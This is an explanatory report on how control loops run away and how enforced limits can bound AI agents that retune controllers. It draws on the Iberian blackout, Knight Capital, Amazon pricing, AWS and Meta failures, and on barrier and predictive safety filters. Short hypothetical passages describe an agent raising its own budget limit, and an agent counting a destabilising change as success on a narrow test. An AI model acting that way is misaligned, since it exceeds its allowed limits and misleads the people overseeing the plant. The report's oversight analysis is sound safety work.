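$$P(s)=\frac{2}{s+1}\times\frac{229}{s^2+30s+229}$$

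This is a transfer function, a notation in which $s$ stands for differentiation in time. The first factor is a slow response with a time constant of one second. The second settles in a fraction of a second, so a designer might reasonably ignore it. A proportional controller with gain $k$ is stable for every positive $k$ if only the first factor exists. With both factors, the motion depends on the roots of

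$$s^3+31s^2+259s+229+458k=0$$

and the swings die out only if $31\times259$ is greater than $229+458k$, which means $k$ must stay below about 17. At that limit the loop oscillates about 2.6 times per second.

An adaptive controller can drift past this limit without any sudden event. Hussain, Matsutani and colleagues (2013), in *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, start from a standard rule that changes the gain in proportion to the measured output times the error. When the target is zero, the error equals the output $y$, and the rule becomes

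$$\frac{dk}{dt}=\gamma y^2$$

where $\gamma$ sets the speed of adaptation. A square is never negative, so the gain can only rise. That is harmless if $y$ goes to zero, because the gain then stops changing. But suppose the sensor has a constant bias of one unit. The measured output then settles near $1/(1+2k)$, which is never zero, and the gain keeps climbing. With $\gamma=1$ and a gain that starts at zero, it reaches 17 after about two hours. By then the measured error has shrunk from 1 to about 0.03, so anyone watching the error would see a controller that had improved steadily until it began to oscillate.

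*Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, 1985) caused a long argument. When the paper was printed, the journal's editor noted that it had spurred discussion for years, and the control theorist Karl Åström supplied a commentary. *Adaptive Control* cites an earlier example of such instability, from 1979.

One proposed remedy was to keep the plant moving by varying its reference signal. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (2021) summarises a 1986 proof by Narendra and Annaswamy that, for one class of adaptive systems, the output and gain stay bounded if the reference signal varies enough compared with the disturbance. They also showed that the gain grows without bound for some disturbances and reference signals. A constant setpoint, which most plants have, is therefore one of the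 harder cases. Varying the reference signal has the same drawback as any test signal.

Another remedy is to cap the adapted gain. Hussain and colleagues describe most earlier replies to Rohrs as qualitative or local, where "local" means valid only near certain starting conditions. They proved that, for a class of plants that includes Rohrs's, a cap keeps the whole system bounded from any starting error and for any bounded reference signal, although the output can still be poor. The cap has to be high enough to control the least stable plant the designer expects and low enough not to excite the neglected dynamics. In the example above, a cap of 10 would prevent the runaway, but choosing it requires some knowledge of the dynamics that the model leaves out.

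A cap on gain can fail, as it did on the X-15. The aircraft's MH-96 controller also had a maximum gain, but that maximum suited thin air and was far above the critical gain in denser air. A fixed cap protects a loop only if the maximum gain is safe where the plant responds most strongly.

Learned models have not removed the difficulty. *Adaptive Control for General Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* (2026) proves stability for a broad class of plants, provided the unmodelled part of the plant stays below a threshold. A larger neural network may leave less of the plant unmodelled, but it can also lower the threshold, so a more accurate model does not necessarily make the loop safer. The paper leaves the size of this trade-off to future research.

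### The Iberian blackout

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, continental Spain and Portugal lost power. The blackout affected 55 million people, according to Bialek's *Iberian blackout*. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts, whose *Expert Panel Final Report* appeared in March 2026. The report describes the blackout as Europe's most severe in over 20 years and the first caused by excess voltage. The panel found no single root cause.

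The explanation depends on reactive power, which flows back and forth in an alternating-current grid without doing useful work. Equipment that produces it raises the local voltage, and equipment that absorbs it lowers the voltage. A transmission line produces a roughly constant amount and absorbs an amount proportional to the square of its current, so lightly loaded lines raise the voltage. For example, if a line produces 100 units and absorbs 80, halving its current reduces the amount it absorbs to 20 and increases its net output from 20 units to 80.

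Spain had few automatic defences against this. About 70% of its generation that day was wind and solar, mostly in the south-west. Spanish rules required those plants to keep a fixed ratio between reactive and real power, so they absorbed reactive power in proportion to their output, whatever the voltage. Bialek counts only ten conventional plants adjusting their reactive power to the voltage, most of them in the centre and north.

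Two oscillations preceded the collapse. From 12:03 to 12:08, the Iberian grid swung at 0.63 Hz, or once every 1.6 seconds. Bialek attributes this swing to malfunctioning controls at an unnamed solar plant. From 12:19 to 12:22, the Iberian grid swung against the grid in eastern Europe at 0.21 Hz, or once every 4.8 seconds. Engineers already knew of this second pattern, which arises when weak links connect large regions.

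The operators responded with the standard measures in a protocol shared by France and Spain, and the oscillations died away. They reconnected ten 400 kV lines to strengthen the network and reduced exports to France by cutting solar output in the south. They also switched off some reactors, which are coils that absorb reactive power, because the voltage had dipped during the swings.

Each of these steps also raised the voltage. With more lines in use and smaller exports, each line carried less current, and with fewer reactors connected, less reactive power was absorbed. Operators began reconnecting reactors while the voltage was still within its permitted range, but they had to switch them by hand. ENTSO-E reports that at 12:32 about 58% of Spain's reactor capacity was connected, and there was no time to add the rest.

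At 12:32:57, plants producing 355 MW in Granada tripped, or disconnected automatically. Another 727 MW tripped in Badajoz at 12:33:16, and 928 MW across five provinces a second later. Each lost plant stopped absorbing reactive power, and the lines that had carried its output now carried less power. This raised the voltage further, which tripped more plants. This positive feedback operated through protection settings that owners had chosen to keep individual plants safe.

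The grid's automatic defences made the problem worse. As generation was lost, the frequency fell, and the grid began cutting off customers to restore the balance. That is the right response to a shortage of generation, but Bialek explains that it also disconnected equipment that was absorbing reactive power and again reduced the load on the lines. By 12:33:21 the alternating-current links to France and Morocco had opened. The whole system collapsed within about 90 seconds of the first plant trip.

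The blackout shows that a correct action on one control loop can destabilise another. The damping measures reduced the oscillations, and load shedding was a correct response to falling frequency. An AI agent assigned to damp oscillations could take the same steps and count them as a success, and a test that measured only the oscillations would not reveal the problem. Before such a change, it is useful to list the other quantities it would affect and check how much margin each has left. The blackout gives no evidence on whether an agent would do this check better or worse than the operators did.

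Fast setpoint changes made the problem worse. Because Spanish wind and solar plants tied their reactive power to their output, a new output target also changed the voltage. The panel found that plants with no limit on how fast they could change output sometimes affected the grid about as abruptly as switching a piece of equipment. A setpoint change may be mild for one plant's own control loop and still disturb the system around it.

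### Recommendations and responsibility

The panel's recommendations on voltage cover the range that grids permit, the control mode of generators, and generators' ability to respond as the voltage changes. Spain permitted up to 435 kV on its 400 kV network, which left little room below the level at which plants disconnect, while Portugal permitted up to 420 kV. Bialek notes that Portugal already required renewable plants to help control the voltage and had no voltage problem of its own until the failure in Spain brought down its grid. Since the blackout, Spain's grid operator has begun authorising renewable plants to help control the voltage too.

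Other recommendations address the settings that make generators, local networks and small units such as rooftop solar disconnect. Many of these settings did not meet requirements or did not fit the needs of the wider grid. The panel also wants the automatic defence plans to account for fast voltage changes, which cutting off customers could not stop.

ENTSO-E calls for better damping, modelling, monitoring and detection of oscillations. Digital Substation, a trade publication, reports that investigators could not fully reconstruct the swings because the grid had too few phasor measurement units, sensors that record its state against a common clock. It says the grid needs more of these sensors, automatic detection of oscillations and standard data sharing, among other changes. It counts 21 recommendations, while PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says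 ENTSO-E report* (2026) counts 23, of which 13 relate directly to root causes. The panel considers the solutions already technically feasible.

Responsibility remains in dispute. The panel's mandate was technical, and its report assigns no liability. Experts from two unaffected operators, in Austria and Hungary, led the panel, but ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) also lists members from Red Eléctrica, the Spanish grid operator, and CNMC, the Spanish regulator. According to Bialek, CNMC opened proceedings in April 2026 against Red Eléctrica over alleged "very serious" infringements and against power companies over alleged "serious" ones.

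The technical findings support more than one account of who was at fault. Red Eléctrica relied on reactors that staff had to switch by hand. Some conventional generators did not meet the requirement to match their reactive-power target at least 75% of the time, but the requirement set no response time and carried no financial penalty. A solar plant that kept its reactive power at the fixed ratio followed the rules but did nothing to counter the rising voltage.

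## What do failures in trading, pricing and cloud computing show?

Much of the Iberian grid's equipment helped to spread the blackout while working as designed. A software controller can fail in a simpler way, by losing a measurement it depends on. On 1 August 2012, the American broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because part of its order router no longer received the count of shares already traded. Conventional software and human decisions caused this loss and other failures in cloud computing, advertising and online bookselling. None of these cases involved an AI agent retuning a controller.

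### Knight Capital's missing count

In 2012 Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. A Knight router named SMARS received "parent" orders from the rest of the firm and sent "child" orders to exchanges until it had filled each parent. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reconstructed the failure in its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013). Knight agreed to the SEC's order without admitting or denying the findings.

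The router worked as a control loop, with the size of the parent order as its setpoint and the number of shares filled so far as its measurement. To buy 500 shares in lots of 100, for example, it would send five child orders and stop when the count reached 500. If the count stayed at zero, the router would keep sending orders.

Knight had created this fault in a routine named Power Peg, which it stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. In 2005, Knight moved the counting function to an earlier point in the router's code without retesting Power Peg, which from then on had no way to stop. The fault stayed hidden for seven years because nothing activated the routine.

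In July 2012 Knight was preparing for a New York Stock Exchange programme for retail orders, which would open on 1 August. Its new code was meant to replace Power Peg, and it reused the flag (a yes-or-no marker on each order) that had once switched Power Peg on. Knight installed the code in stages from 27 July, and a technician missed one of the eight servers. No second person checked the work, and no written procedure required it. Installing in stages gave little protection because no orders for the programme arrived until 1 August.

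That morning seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag activated Power Peg. From 212 parent orders, SMARS produced about 4 million trades, an average of nearly 19,000 each, covering 397 million shares in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with unintended long positions of about $3.5 billion and short positions of about $3.15 billion. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the parent orders were filled, but this never reached SMARS.

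This failure differed from the growing swings in the ad-pacing example. With the count cut off, the router's trades had no effect on its error, which stayed constant. Smaller or slower child orders would have reduced the losses per minute, but no gain setting would have stopped them. The trades did affect the market. In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of the trading volume and the price moved by more than 10%.

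### Warnings, limits and the roll-back

Knight had a chance to find the fault before the market opened at 9:30. From about 8:01, an internal system sent staff 97 automatic emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

Once trading began, the unwanted positions built up in an account with a $2 million limit, but nothing connected that limit to the router. The positions eventually totalled about $6.65 billion, counting both purchases and sales, and at the average rate they would have passed $2 million in about a second. Knight also limited the price of each order, but that limit did not cover orders received before the opening and intended for the opening auction, such as these 212. Another trading group at the firm had an automatic shutdown for certain strategies.

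Senior staff saw the positions growing when the market opened. Their monitoring tool did not display the limits or raise alarms, and it fell behind when volume was high. The account also held positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the new ones came from.

Engineers searched for the cause while the router kept trading. In one attempt at a fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which restored the old software. That software was harmless only when no order carried the flag that activated Power Peg. Incoming orders still carried it, so the change spread the fault to those seven servers. Engineers could have disconnected the router without knowing the cause, but the SEC found that Knight had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

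The SEC lists several measures that could have prevented the loss, including a second check of the installation, a retest in 2005 and proper monitoring of the emails. Each addresses one step in the events that led to this loss, whereas a control that compared the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it would catch excess orders whatever their cause. Knight had an earlier warning in October 2011, when a trading desk mistakenly used test data for live quotes and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but did not consider whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders. It later paid $12 million to settle what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the market access rule.

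### A book priced at $23.7 million

Two booksellers on Amazon produced a real case of the runaway prices described earlier, in which each seller's software multiplies the other's price. The biologist Michael Eisen was looking for *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print genetics textbook, and found two new copies priced at $1,730,045.91 and $2,198,177.95. He described the case in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (2011), and Gawker's *Why Amazon Charged $23,698,655.93 for a Genetics Textbook* repeats his main figures.

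Once a day, a seller named profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of a rival, bordeebook. Several hours later, bordeebook reset its own price to 1.270589 times profnath's. One full round therefore multiplied both prices by

$$0.9983 \times 1.270589 \approx 1.268$$

The prices rose by about 27% a day and doubled in just under three days. At that rate, a price of $2,198,177.95 reaches about $23.7 million after ten daily rounds, which agrees with the published dates. January Magazine's *The 23 Million Dollar Book* (2011) reports that Eisen watched the prices from 8 to 18 April, and The Scholarly Kitchen's *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (2011) dates the peak of $23,698,655.93 to 18 April.

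Profnath then noticed and cut its price to $106.23. If the price had started near that level and risen at the same pace throughout, the climb would have taken about 52 days, so the sellers had probably overlooked it for weeks.

Each rule made sense to its owner. Profnath wanted to be slightly cheaper than its rival. Eisen guessed that bordeebook did not have the book and charged more because it would have to buy a copy elsewhere to fill an order. If bordeebook kept the same markup, profnath could have brought the prices down only by undercutting it by more than 21%, which no seller trying to be slightly cheaper would choose to do.

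A price ceiling in either seller's rule would have stopped both prices from rising. If bordeebook had capped its price at $200, profnath's would have settled at $199.66. Each rule seems to have responded only to the rival's price, even though Amazon also listed 15 used copies from $35.54 and a long period without sales would have been a sign of trouble.

Rules of this type can also push prices down. A Financial Times passage quoted in *Sellers on Amazon use automatic tools which pushed a book on flies* (Hern, 2012) described software that keeps a seller's price $1 below its rivals'. If two sellers used that rule, the price would fall by $2 per round until one of them reached a floor. A downward spiral can make sellers sell at a loss, while an upward one costs them little more than lost sales.

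### Health checks at AWS

On 19 and 20 October 2025, an outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, disrupted customers of its Northern Virginia data centres. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces a chain of failures that began late on 19 October, Pacific time, in the software that maintains network addresses for DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services depend on.

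One program writes plans that list which addresses to use, and three independent copies of a second program apply them. Before applying a plan, each copy checks once that its plan is newer than the last one applied. That night one copy was unusually slow. By the time it reached DynamoDB's main address, another copy had applied a much newer plan, which the slow copy overwrote with its old one. A clean-up process then deleted the old plan, which left DynamoDB with no addresses. Any slow supervisor can make the same mistake, because conditions may change between when it chooses a setting and when it applies it.

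Engineers restored the addresses by 2:25 AM, but a second system stayed jammed. It had to renew its connections to a very large number of physical servers before customers could start new virtual machines on them. The renewals took so long that they timed out and rejoined the queue, so repairing the original fault could not clear the jam. Engineers had no established procedure for clearing it. At 4:14 AM they cut the incoming work and began restarting selected machines, and the system had recovered by 5:28 AM.

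The backlog then affected the load balancers, which spread customers' traffic over many servers. A separate system regularly checks the equipment and, when something fails a check, removes its address from the list in use. New virtual machines were receiving their network settings late, and the checking system brought them into service before those settings had fully arrived. Some checks therefore failed on healthy equipment and passed the next time, so the system kept removing capacity and putting it back.

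This alternation increased the load on the checking system, which slowed it down. The delayed checks then triggered automatic failover, which stops a load balancer from using an entire availability zone (a separate group of data centres). False readings had caused the loop first to oscillate and then to take a much larger action.

Removing a zone by mistake can hurt customers even when nothing is broken. Suppose an application receives 100 requests per second and runs in three zones that can each handle 40. Removing one zone leaves capacity for 80, so a fifth of the requests fail.

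Connection errors began at 5:30 AM, and AWS's monitoring detected the problem at 6:52. Automatic failover was causing errors by taking healthy equipment out of service, so engineers disabled it at 9:36. The equipment returned to service, and the increased errors ended. Engineers turned failover back on at 2:09 PM, after new virtual machines were starting normally again. For the four and a half hours in between, they accepted the risk that a zone would break down and the load balancers would not fail over automatically.

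AWS said it would add a "velocity control" to limit how much capacity one load balancer can remove when health checks trigger failover. Such a limit works even if the measurements are wrong. In the example, a limit of 10% would leave capacity for 108 requests per second, and a false alarm would cause no failures. But if a zone had really failed, the load balancer would keep sending about a quarter of the requests to dead servers.

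Whether that is a good trade depends on spare capacity. When each of the three zones can handle 40, removing a failed zone completely still loses a fifth of the requests, so the limit makes a real failure only slightly worse. If each zone could handle 50, the other two could carry all the traffic. Complete removal would then lose no requests, whether the alarm was true or false, so the limit would only do harm.

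### A loose limit at Meta

On 23 April 2023, the advertising system of Meta, the owner of Facebook, spent many advertisers' daily budgets within hours. The overspend is well documented, but Meta never published a technical explanation. In its fullest statement, reported in Search Engine Land's *Meta starts refunding advertisers for overspending glitch*, Meta blamed "a technical issue in our automated systems" for faster spending and more variable costs.

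The best evidence concerns spending limits and comes from advertising on Meta. Many advertisers rely on a cost cap, the most they will pay for each sale, and set a daily budget far above their usual spending so that their ads keep running on an unusually good day. AdExchanger's *This Is What Caused Meta's Overspending Glitch* reports that the cost caps stopped working, which left only the daily budget to limit spending. One advertiser who usually spent $2,000 to $3,000 on a Sunday had a daily budget of $50,000, and the account spent $60,000 on the morning of the glitch. AdExchanger's *How Meta Has (Or Hasn't) Responded To A Major Account Overspend Error* describes a clothing seller who normally spent $50 to $150 on a Sunday. Her budget was $10,000, and Meta charged her $12,500.

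Meta's rules let it exceed a daily budget by up to 25%, and a spokesperson told Gizmodo in *Facebook's Ad System Went Nuts and Ripped Off Customers* that the company had no evidence of going further. Both of these cases fit that statement, at 20% and 25% over budget. But on the first day, advertisers told AdExchanger for *More Than A Bug?* that campaigns had spent more than double their daily limits. If Meta is right, no campaign went more than 25% over budget. Even so, that limit gave the clothing seller little protection, because she had set her budget for a kind of day that almost never occurred.

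The reports disagree about the cost caps. MediaPost's *Advertisers Advised To Pursue Meta For Refunds For Delivery, Overspend Glitch* states that campaigns with caps were not affected. AdExchanger, citing advertisers and what Meta's sales representatives had told them, linked the fault to accounts that used a particular optimisation tool. Both reports could be partly right if the caps failed only on those accounts.

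MediaPost also cites data from the analytics firm Varos, in which ad prices at least doubled for about 36% of some 3,000 advertisers. Varos's chief executive called it a "bidding war for nothing". Many campaigns spending too fast in the same auctions would raise prices for one another, like the two coupled campaigns in the earlier example, but nobody outside Meta can confirm that this caused the increases.

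The timing is uncertain too. AdExchanger put the overspending between roughly 2 and 8 AM Eastern time, while Meta's notice, reproduced in Value Added Resource's *Facebook Ads Glitch Sends Brands Into Panic* (2023), gave a start time equivalent to 4 AM. Meta temporarily stopped placing ads on its network of outside apps and sites. Meta marked the fault as resolved at 7:40 PM, according to MediaPost's *System Glitch Causes Significant Facebook Advertising Overspend*.

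### Signals, bounds and reaction time

| Incident | Missing or false signal | Missing bound | Time until people stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book prices, 2011 | Sales, and any price except the rival's | A price ceiling | At least 10 days, probably weeks |
| Knight Capital, 2012 | Count of shares already filled | A position limit able to block orders | About 45 minutes |
| Meta ads, 2023 | Not made public | A daily limit close to normal spending | Unclear; marked resolved about 16 hours after the start Meta gave |
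| AWS load balancers, 2025 | True health of the equipment | A limit on capacity removed | About 4 hours |

The book's price went uncorrected the longest but did the least damage, because it could rise for weeks at little cost to anyone. Knight lost an average of about $10 million for every minute the router ran, so it would have lost roughly $50 million even if a team had disconnected the router in five minutes. A person can therefore be an adequate safeguard for a slow loop with small stakes, but a loop as fast as Knight's needs an automatic limit.

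Faster detection would have helped only to a limited extent, because most of the time went on working out what was wrong and what to do about it. Knight's staff saw the positions at the open but still needed most of an hour to stop the faulty trading. At AWS, monitoring took 82 minutes to detect the fault, and engineers took another 164 minutes to stop it. The main advantage of a bound over an alarm is that it works without anyone having to diagnose the fault.

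The information the controllers lacked was often available elsewhere. Knight's own systems had recorded the filled orders, and Amazon displayed the used copies next to the new ones. An AI agent with access to such records might notice a mismatch that a narrow controller misses, and it could have read the 97 emails at Knight. But these incidents don't show whether an agent would have understood the information in time.

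Agents are also gaining the power to change the bounds. *The week AI agents got the ad account* (Rijo, 2026) reports that they received write access to live ad campaigns in August 2026. By November, Google had let them write to its Ads accounts, according to *The Trade Desk posts its first revenue decline since its 2016 listing* (Rijo, 2026). Like the clothing seller, an agent that could edit budgets might raise a daily limit from $500 to $10,000 to avoid missing a good sales day.

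## Which limits can be enforced on the changes an agent makes?

A limit such as a daily budget doesn't constrain an agent that can edit it. Separate software that the agent can't alter therefore has to check each change before it reaches the controller. The simplest limits are fixed numbers, such as a highest and a lowest setpoint. Other methods use a model of the plant to predict the effects of an action. They can leave the agent more freedom, but their guarantees depend on how accurate the model is.

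### Fixed bounds on settings

| Bound | Example | What it prevents | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range | Setpoint between 18 and 24 °C | A wildly wrong value, such as 200 instead of 20 | A jump from one end to the other; a bad combination of permitted values |
| Maximum step | No gain changes by more than 10% at a time | A sudden jolt to the plant | Slow drift: 24 rises of 10% make a gain almost ten times larger |
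| Dwell time | Ten minutes between changes | Instability caused by switching; reacting before the last change has taken effect | A bad setting that stays in force for the whole wait |
| Proved region of gains | Only combinations that pass a stability test | An unstable loop, for any plant in a stated range | A stable loop that is slow or swings for a long time |

According to Du and Chan, language models lack the boundedness that stability analyses of learned controllers rely on. Enforcing a range provides that boundedness, and also catches typing errors. If the right setpoint is 21 °C and the software accepts only 18 to 24 °C, the accepted setpoint can't be off by more than three degrees.

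A dwell time also delays correcting a mistake. The rule can exempt one return to trusted settings, because a single extra switch can't keep a disturbance growing.

For gains, a separate range for each one is not enough, because the safe value of one gain can depend on another. Suppose a plant responds to its input with strength $b$ through two lags of one minute each, and the controller has only proportional and integral terms. The loop's motion depends on the roots of

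$$s^3+2s^2+(1+bK_p)s+bK_i=0$$

The Routh–Hurwitz test, a standard check on such polynomials, shows that with positive gains the loop is stable exactly when

$$K_i < 2K_p + \frac{2}{b}$$

With $b=1$ and $K_i=3$, the loop is stable at $K_p=1$ but unstable at $K_p=0.2$, so an agent that lowered the proportional gain out of caution could destabilise it. If the engineer knows only that $b$ lies between 0.5 and 1.5, the strictest condition comes from $b=1.5$, which gives $K_i<2K_p+1.33$. Any pair of gains that meets this condition is stable for every plant in the range. However, the condition slows the response of weak plants, since one with $b=0.5$ would be stable for $K_i$ up to $2K_p+4$. The proof applies only if $b$ stays constant or changes slowly while the loop runs.

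*A Physics-Informed Framework for PID Tuning of Chemical Processes* (Shou, Hong and colleagues, 2026) applies the Routh–Hurwitz test to gains that a language model proposes for simulated processes. During training, gains that fail the test receive the lowest score, however good the response otherwise looks. This penalty makes unstable proposals rarer, but blocking them requires a check on the model's final answer. *Constraint-Aware Discrete-Time PID Gain Optimization for Robotic Joint Control Under Actuator Saturation* (2026) combines stability formulas with a detector that stops a trial as soon as the motion starts to diverge. The detector covers cases that the formulas miss, but it allows a brief disturbance.

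### Limits on average cost

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its policy, the rule by which it chooses actions. A reward for saving energy would teach a cooling policy to let rooms overheat, so constrained reinforcement learning adds a separate cost, such as the number of overheated hours, and a limit $d$ on its expected total $C$:

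$$\text{maximise } \mathbb{E}[R] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C]\le d$$

The usual way to enforce the limit is to put a price $\lambda$, the Lagrange multiplier, on each unit of cost. Training then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[R]-\lambda\,(\mathbb{E}[C]-d)$$

and adjusts the price as it goes. If the policy exceeds the limit, the price rises. If the policy stays below the limit, the price falls, but never below zero. Suppose that each overheated hour saves $40 of electricity. A price of $10 won't deter the policy, and the price keeps climbing until another hour of heat no longer pays. Since $\lambda$ is a running sum of past excesses, it behaves like the integral term of a PID controller, and the price and the policy can chase each other in swings during training.

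A limit on expected overheating still allows rare, severe episodes. Suppose the limit is an average of one overheated hour a month. A policy that causes none in 99 months and 100 hours in the hundredth meets that limit, but 100 hours may destroy servers that can tolerate one. By Markov's inequality, an average of one hour guarantees only that no more than 1% of months reach 100 hours. To lower that bound to one month in 10,000, the engineer would have to cut the permitted average to 36 seconds a month.

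In *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018) use a stricter definition, calling a system safe at level $p$ if, with probability at least $p$, it respects every limit at every step. If the 100-hour failure has a 1% chance of occurring each month, the chance of ten years without one is only 30%. They add that when training builds safety into a policy, the assurance applies to that policy and may not carry over to another task.

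*A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) describes constrained learning as trading strict guarantees for average ones. The average is taken over the conditions in training, and the policy may break the limit many times while it learns. Once training is over, the method needs no extra calculation.

There is little evidence from real equipment, even for reinforcement learning without such a constraint. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Shallow Controllers*, Lawrence, Forbes and colleagues (2021) found that only a handful of studies on process control included real-world validation. They used a physical two-tank rig in a Honeywell laboratory, where the learning algorithm adjusted the gains of the PID controller for the water level. The design limited the risk because the algorithm could change only four numbers in a familiar controller, engineers could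 start it from gains they considered safe, and a separate pump-flow controller stayed fixed. They also proposed that researchers report, for every such test, whether the loop became unstable during training as well as afterwards.

### Barrier functions

A control barrier function limits every step instead of the average. Engineers choose a function $b$ of the plant's state that is positive inside the limits, zero at the edge and negative outside. For a room at temperature $T$ with a limit of 27 °C, $b=27-T$ is simply the remaining margin. The margin may shrink by at most a fixed fraction $\alpha$ per step:

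$$b_{t+1}\ge(1-\alpha)\,b_t$$

At 25 °C the margin is two degrees. With $\alpha=\tfrac14$, at least 1.5 degrees of that margin must remain after the next step, so the next temperature may not exceed 25.5 °C. If the room warms as much as allowed at each step, the next two limits are 25.88 °C and 26.16 °C. The permitted rise gets smaller as the room warms, and the room never passes 27 °C.

A safety filter applies this rule to whatever the agent or controller requests. Suppose the room warms by 1 °C per step without cooling, and full cooling subtracts 2 °C from that change, so that $T_{t+1}=T_t+1-2u$ for a cooling level $u$ between 0 and 1. At 25 °C, a request for 10% cooling would lead to 25.8 °C. The filter raises the level to 25%, the smallest change that meets the rule. It would pass a request for 40% unchanged.

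The guarantee is that a plant that starts inside the limits stays inside them, a property engineers call forward invariance. The guarantee requires an accurate prediction of the next step and enough cooling power. If a heatwave raises the warming to 2.5 °C per step, the room gains 0.5 °C per step even at full cooling. The rule permits that rise at 25 °C, but one step later, at 25.5 °C, no available action satisfies it.

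Once someone has found a valid barrier function, the filter checks only one condition per step, but finding the function is harder. Schoellig and colleagues explain that a barrier function usually certifies only part of the safe region. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability maps that region much more fully by working backwards from violations over a grid of possible states. With 100 grid points per variable, a plant with three variables needs a million points and one with six needs a trillion.

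A filter can enforce limits without slowing learning. In an example by Schoellig and colleagues, a program learned to balance a pole on a moving cart while a barrier filter kept the cart within set positions. The program reached high scores in fewer trials than an unfiltered version.

A filter on the cooling level can keep a room within the 27 °C limit without keeping its temperature steady. The temperature could still swing between 20 and 26 °C all day, so the filter can't replace a stability test on the gains.

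Filters can also hide an agent's mistakes. If the filter corrects a hundred unsafe requests a day, operators can't tell from the room's temperature that the agent is performing badly. *Who Earns the Safety?* (2026) proposes measuring violations both before and after filtering, and adds a stress test with the runtime guard switched off. The count before filtering is also useful on a live plant, because it shows how much harm would follow if the filter failed. Researchers can run the riskier stress test in simulation.

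### Barrier filters for buildings and grids

An engineer can also try to prove that a learned policy stays within its limits without a filter. Ziadi, Rochd and colleagues (2026) did this for heating and cooling in *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings*. They calculated a Lipschitz constant for the trained neural network, which bounds how fast its output can change as its inputs change, and used it to prove forward invariance with a margin of 2.003 °C. The certified policy cut comfort violations by 67% compared with rule-based control. Because a third of the violations remained, the certificate can't cover those same comfort limits under the same conditions. The paper's headline energy saving of 27.6% came from a policy trained with a different algorithm.

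One reason to use filters on power grids is that an operator may not be able to verify every controller. *A Roadmap for Climate-Relevant Robotics Research* (2025) explains that grid operators have to plan for the worst case, while manufacturers keep improving their controllers and may refuse to share the details. A filter between the controller and the grid would give the operator a smaller component to check.

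*Decentralized Control Barrier Function Filters for Frequency Containment With Inverters* (Ajeyemi and Dall'Anese, 2026) describes such filters for inverters, the electronics that connect solar plants and batteries to the grid. The filters limit how far the frequency falls or rises after a sudden mismatch between generation and demand. The ideal version would need a central computer with a model of the whole grid. The practical version uses only each inverter's own estimates of the frequency and its rate of change, but it loses the exact guarantee. Ajeyemi and Dall'Anese therefore calculated how far the practical filter can depart from the ideal one and how large the resulting violations of the frequency limits could be. They tested the practical filter in a detailed simulation of a standard 39-node grid.

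A hard limit can be easier to guarantee when it applies to the device itself. *Grid-Forming Control with Assignable Voltage Regulation Guarantees and Safety-Critical Current Limiting* (2026) proves that a barrier filter always keeps an inverter's current below its maximum if the grid voltage stays bounded.

For filters on many devices, *Multi-time-scale Control of Power Systems* (2026) asks how to keep the safety conditions achievable when batteries have limited energy, and how to preserve stability when filters interact with different devices. It also warns about lag in the frequency measurement. Any of these problems can invalidate a proof that assumes one ideal device. If hundreds of inverters respond to the same frequency dip, their corrections add up, as with the two competing ad campaigns. A frequency filter also does not limit voltage, which rose out of control in the Iberian blackout.

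### Predictive safety filters

A one-step rule fails when an action takes time to work. Suppose a room warms by 0.5 °C per step and a chiller starts cooling it two steps after being ordered to start. At 25.8 °C, an agent proposes to leave the chiller off for one more step. The room would peak at 27.3 °C, compared with 26.8 °C if the agent ordered the chiller to start now. The next reading will be 26.3 °C in both cases, so checking that reading alone can't show which choice is safe.

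A predictive safety filter allows an action only if there is a safe way to continue after it. In Wabersich and Zeilinger's design, the filter searches at each step for a plan that starts as close as possible to the requested action, stays within the limits at every later step, and ends in a terminal safe set. This set is a small region where a known controller can keep the plant safe indefinitely. The filter applies the plan's first action and searches again at the next step. If it finds no new plan, it follows the rest of the previous one, and then the known controller takes over. In the chiller example, the filter would allow the delay at 25.4 °C, where the room would peak at 26.9 °C, and block it at 25.8 °C.

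The version of the filter for uncertain plants guarantees safety with a chosen probability. It tightens the limits further ahead in its plan, where its predictions are less certain. It assumes the model's stated uncertainty is correct and the plant starts from a state with a safe plan. The filter does not depend on how the controller chose its request, so Wabersich and Zeilinger suggest it could also correct a human driver.

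Each search takes computing time. It is a routine calculation for a linear plant with simple limits, but a harder problem for a nonlinear plant, with no assurance of finding the best answer quickly. Schoellig and colleagues describe a related method that needs less computation, model predictive shielding, which simulates one fixed backup controller instead of searching over all plans but rejects some actions that a full search would accept.

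Wabersich and Zeilinger tested their filter on a simulated pendulum. *A predictive safety filter for learning-based racing control* (2021) applies the idea to a racing vehicle and reports that the filter kept it safe under any unsafe command. On a vehicle, the filter must finish each search very quickly. A cooling plant changes over minutes, which leaves far more time for each search, but its model is often less accurate.

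### Handing over to a fallback controller

*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes the Simplex design, in which an untrusted high-performance controller runs the plant and a monitor can switch to a safe controller. The design doesn't alter individual actions. Engineers originally proposed it for testing new controllers on safety-critical systems and for updating controllers while they ran. For a supervisory agent, the safe controller could be the existing PID loop with its last trusted settings.

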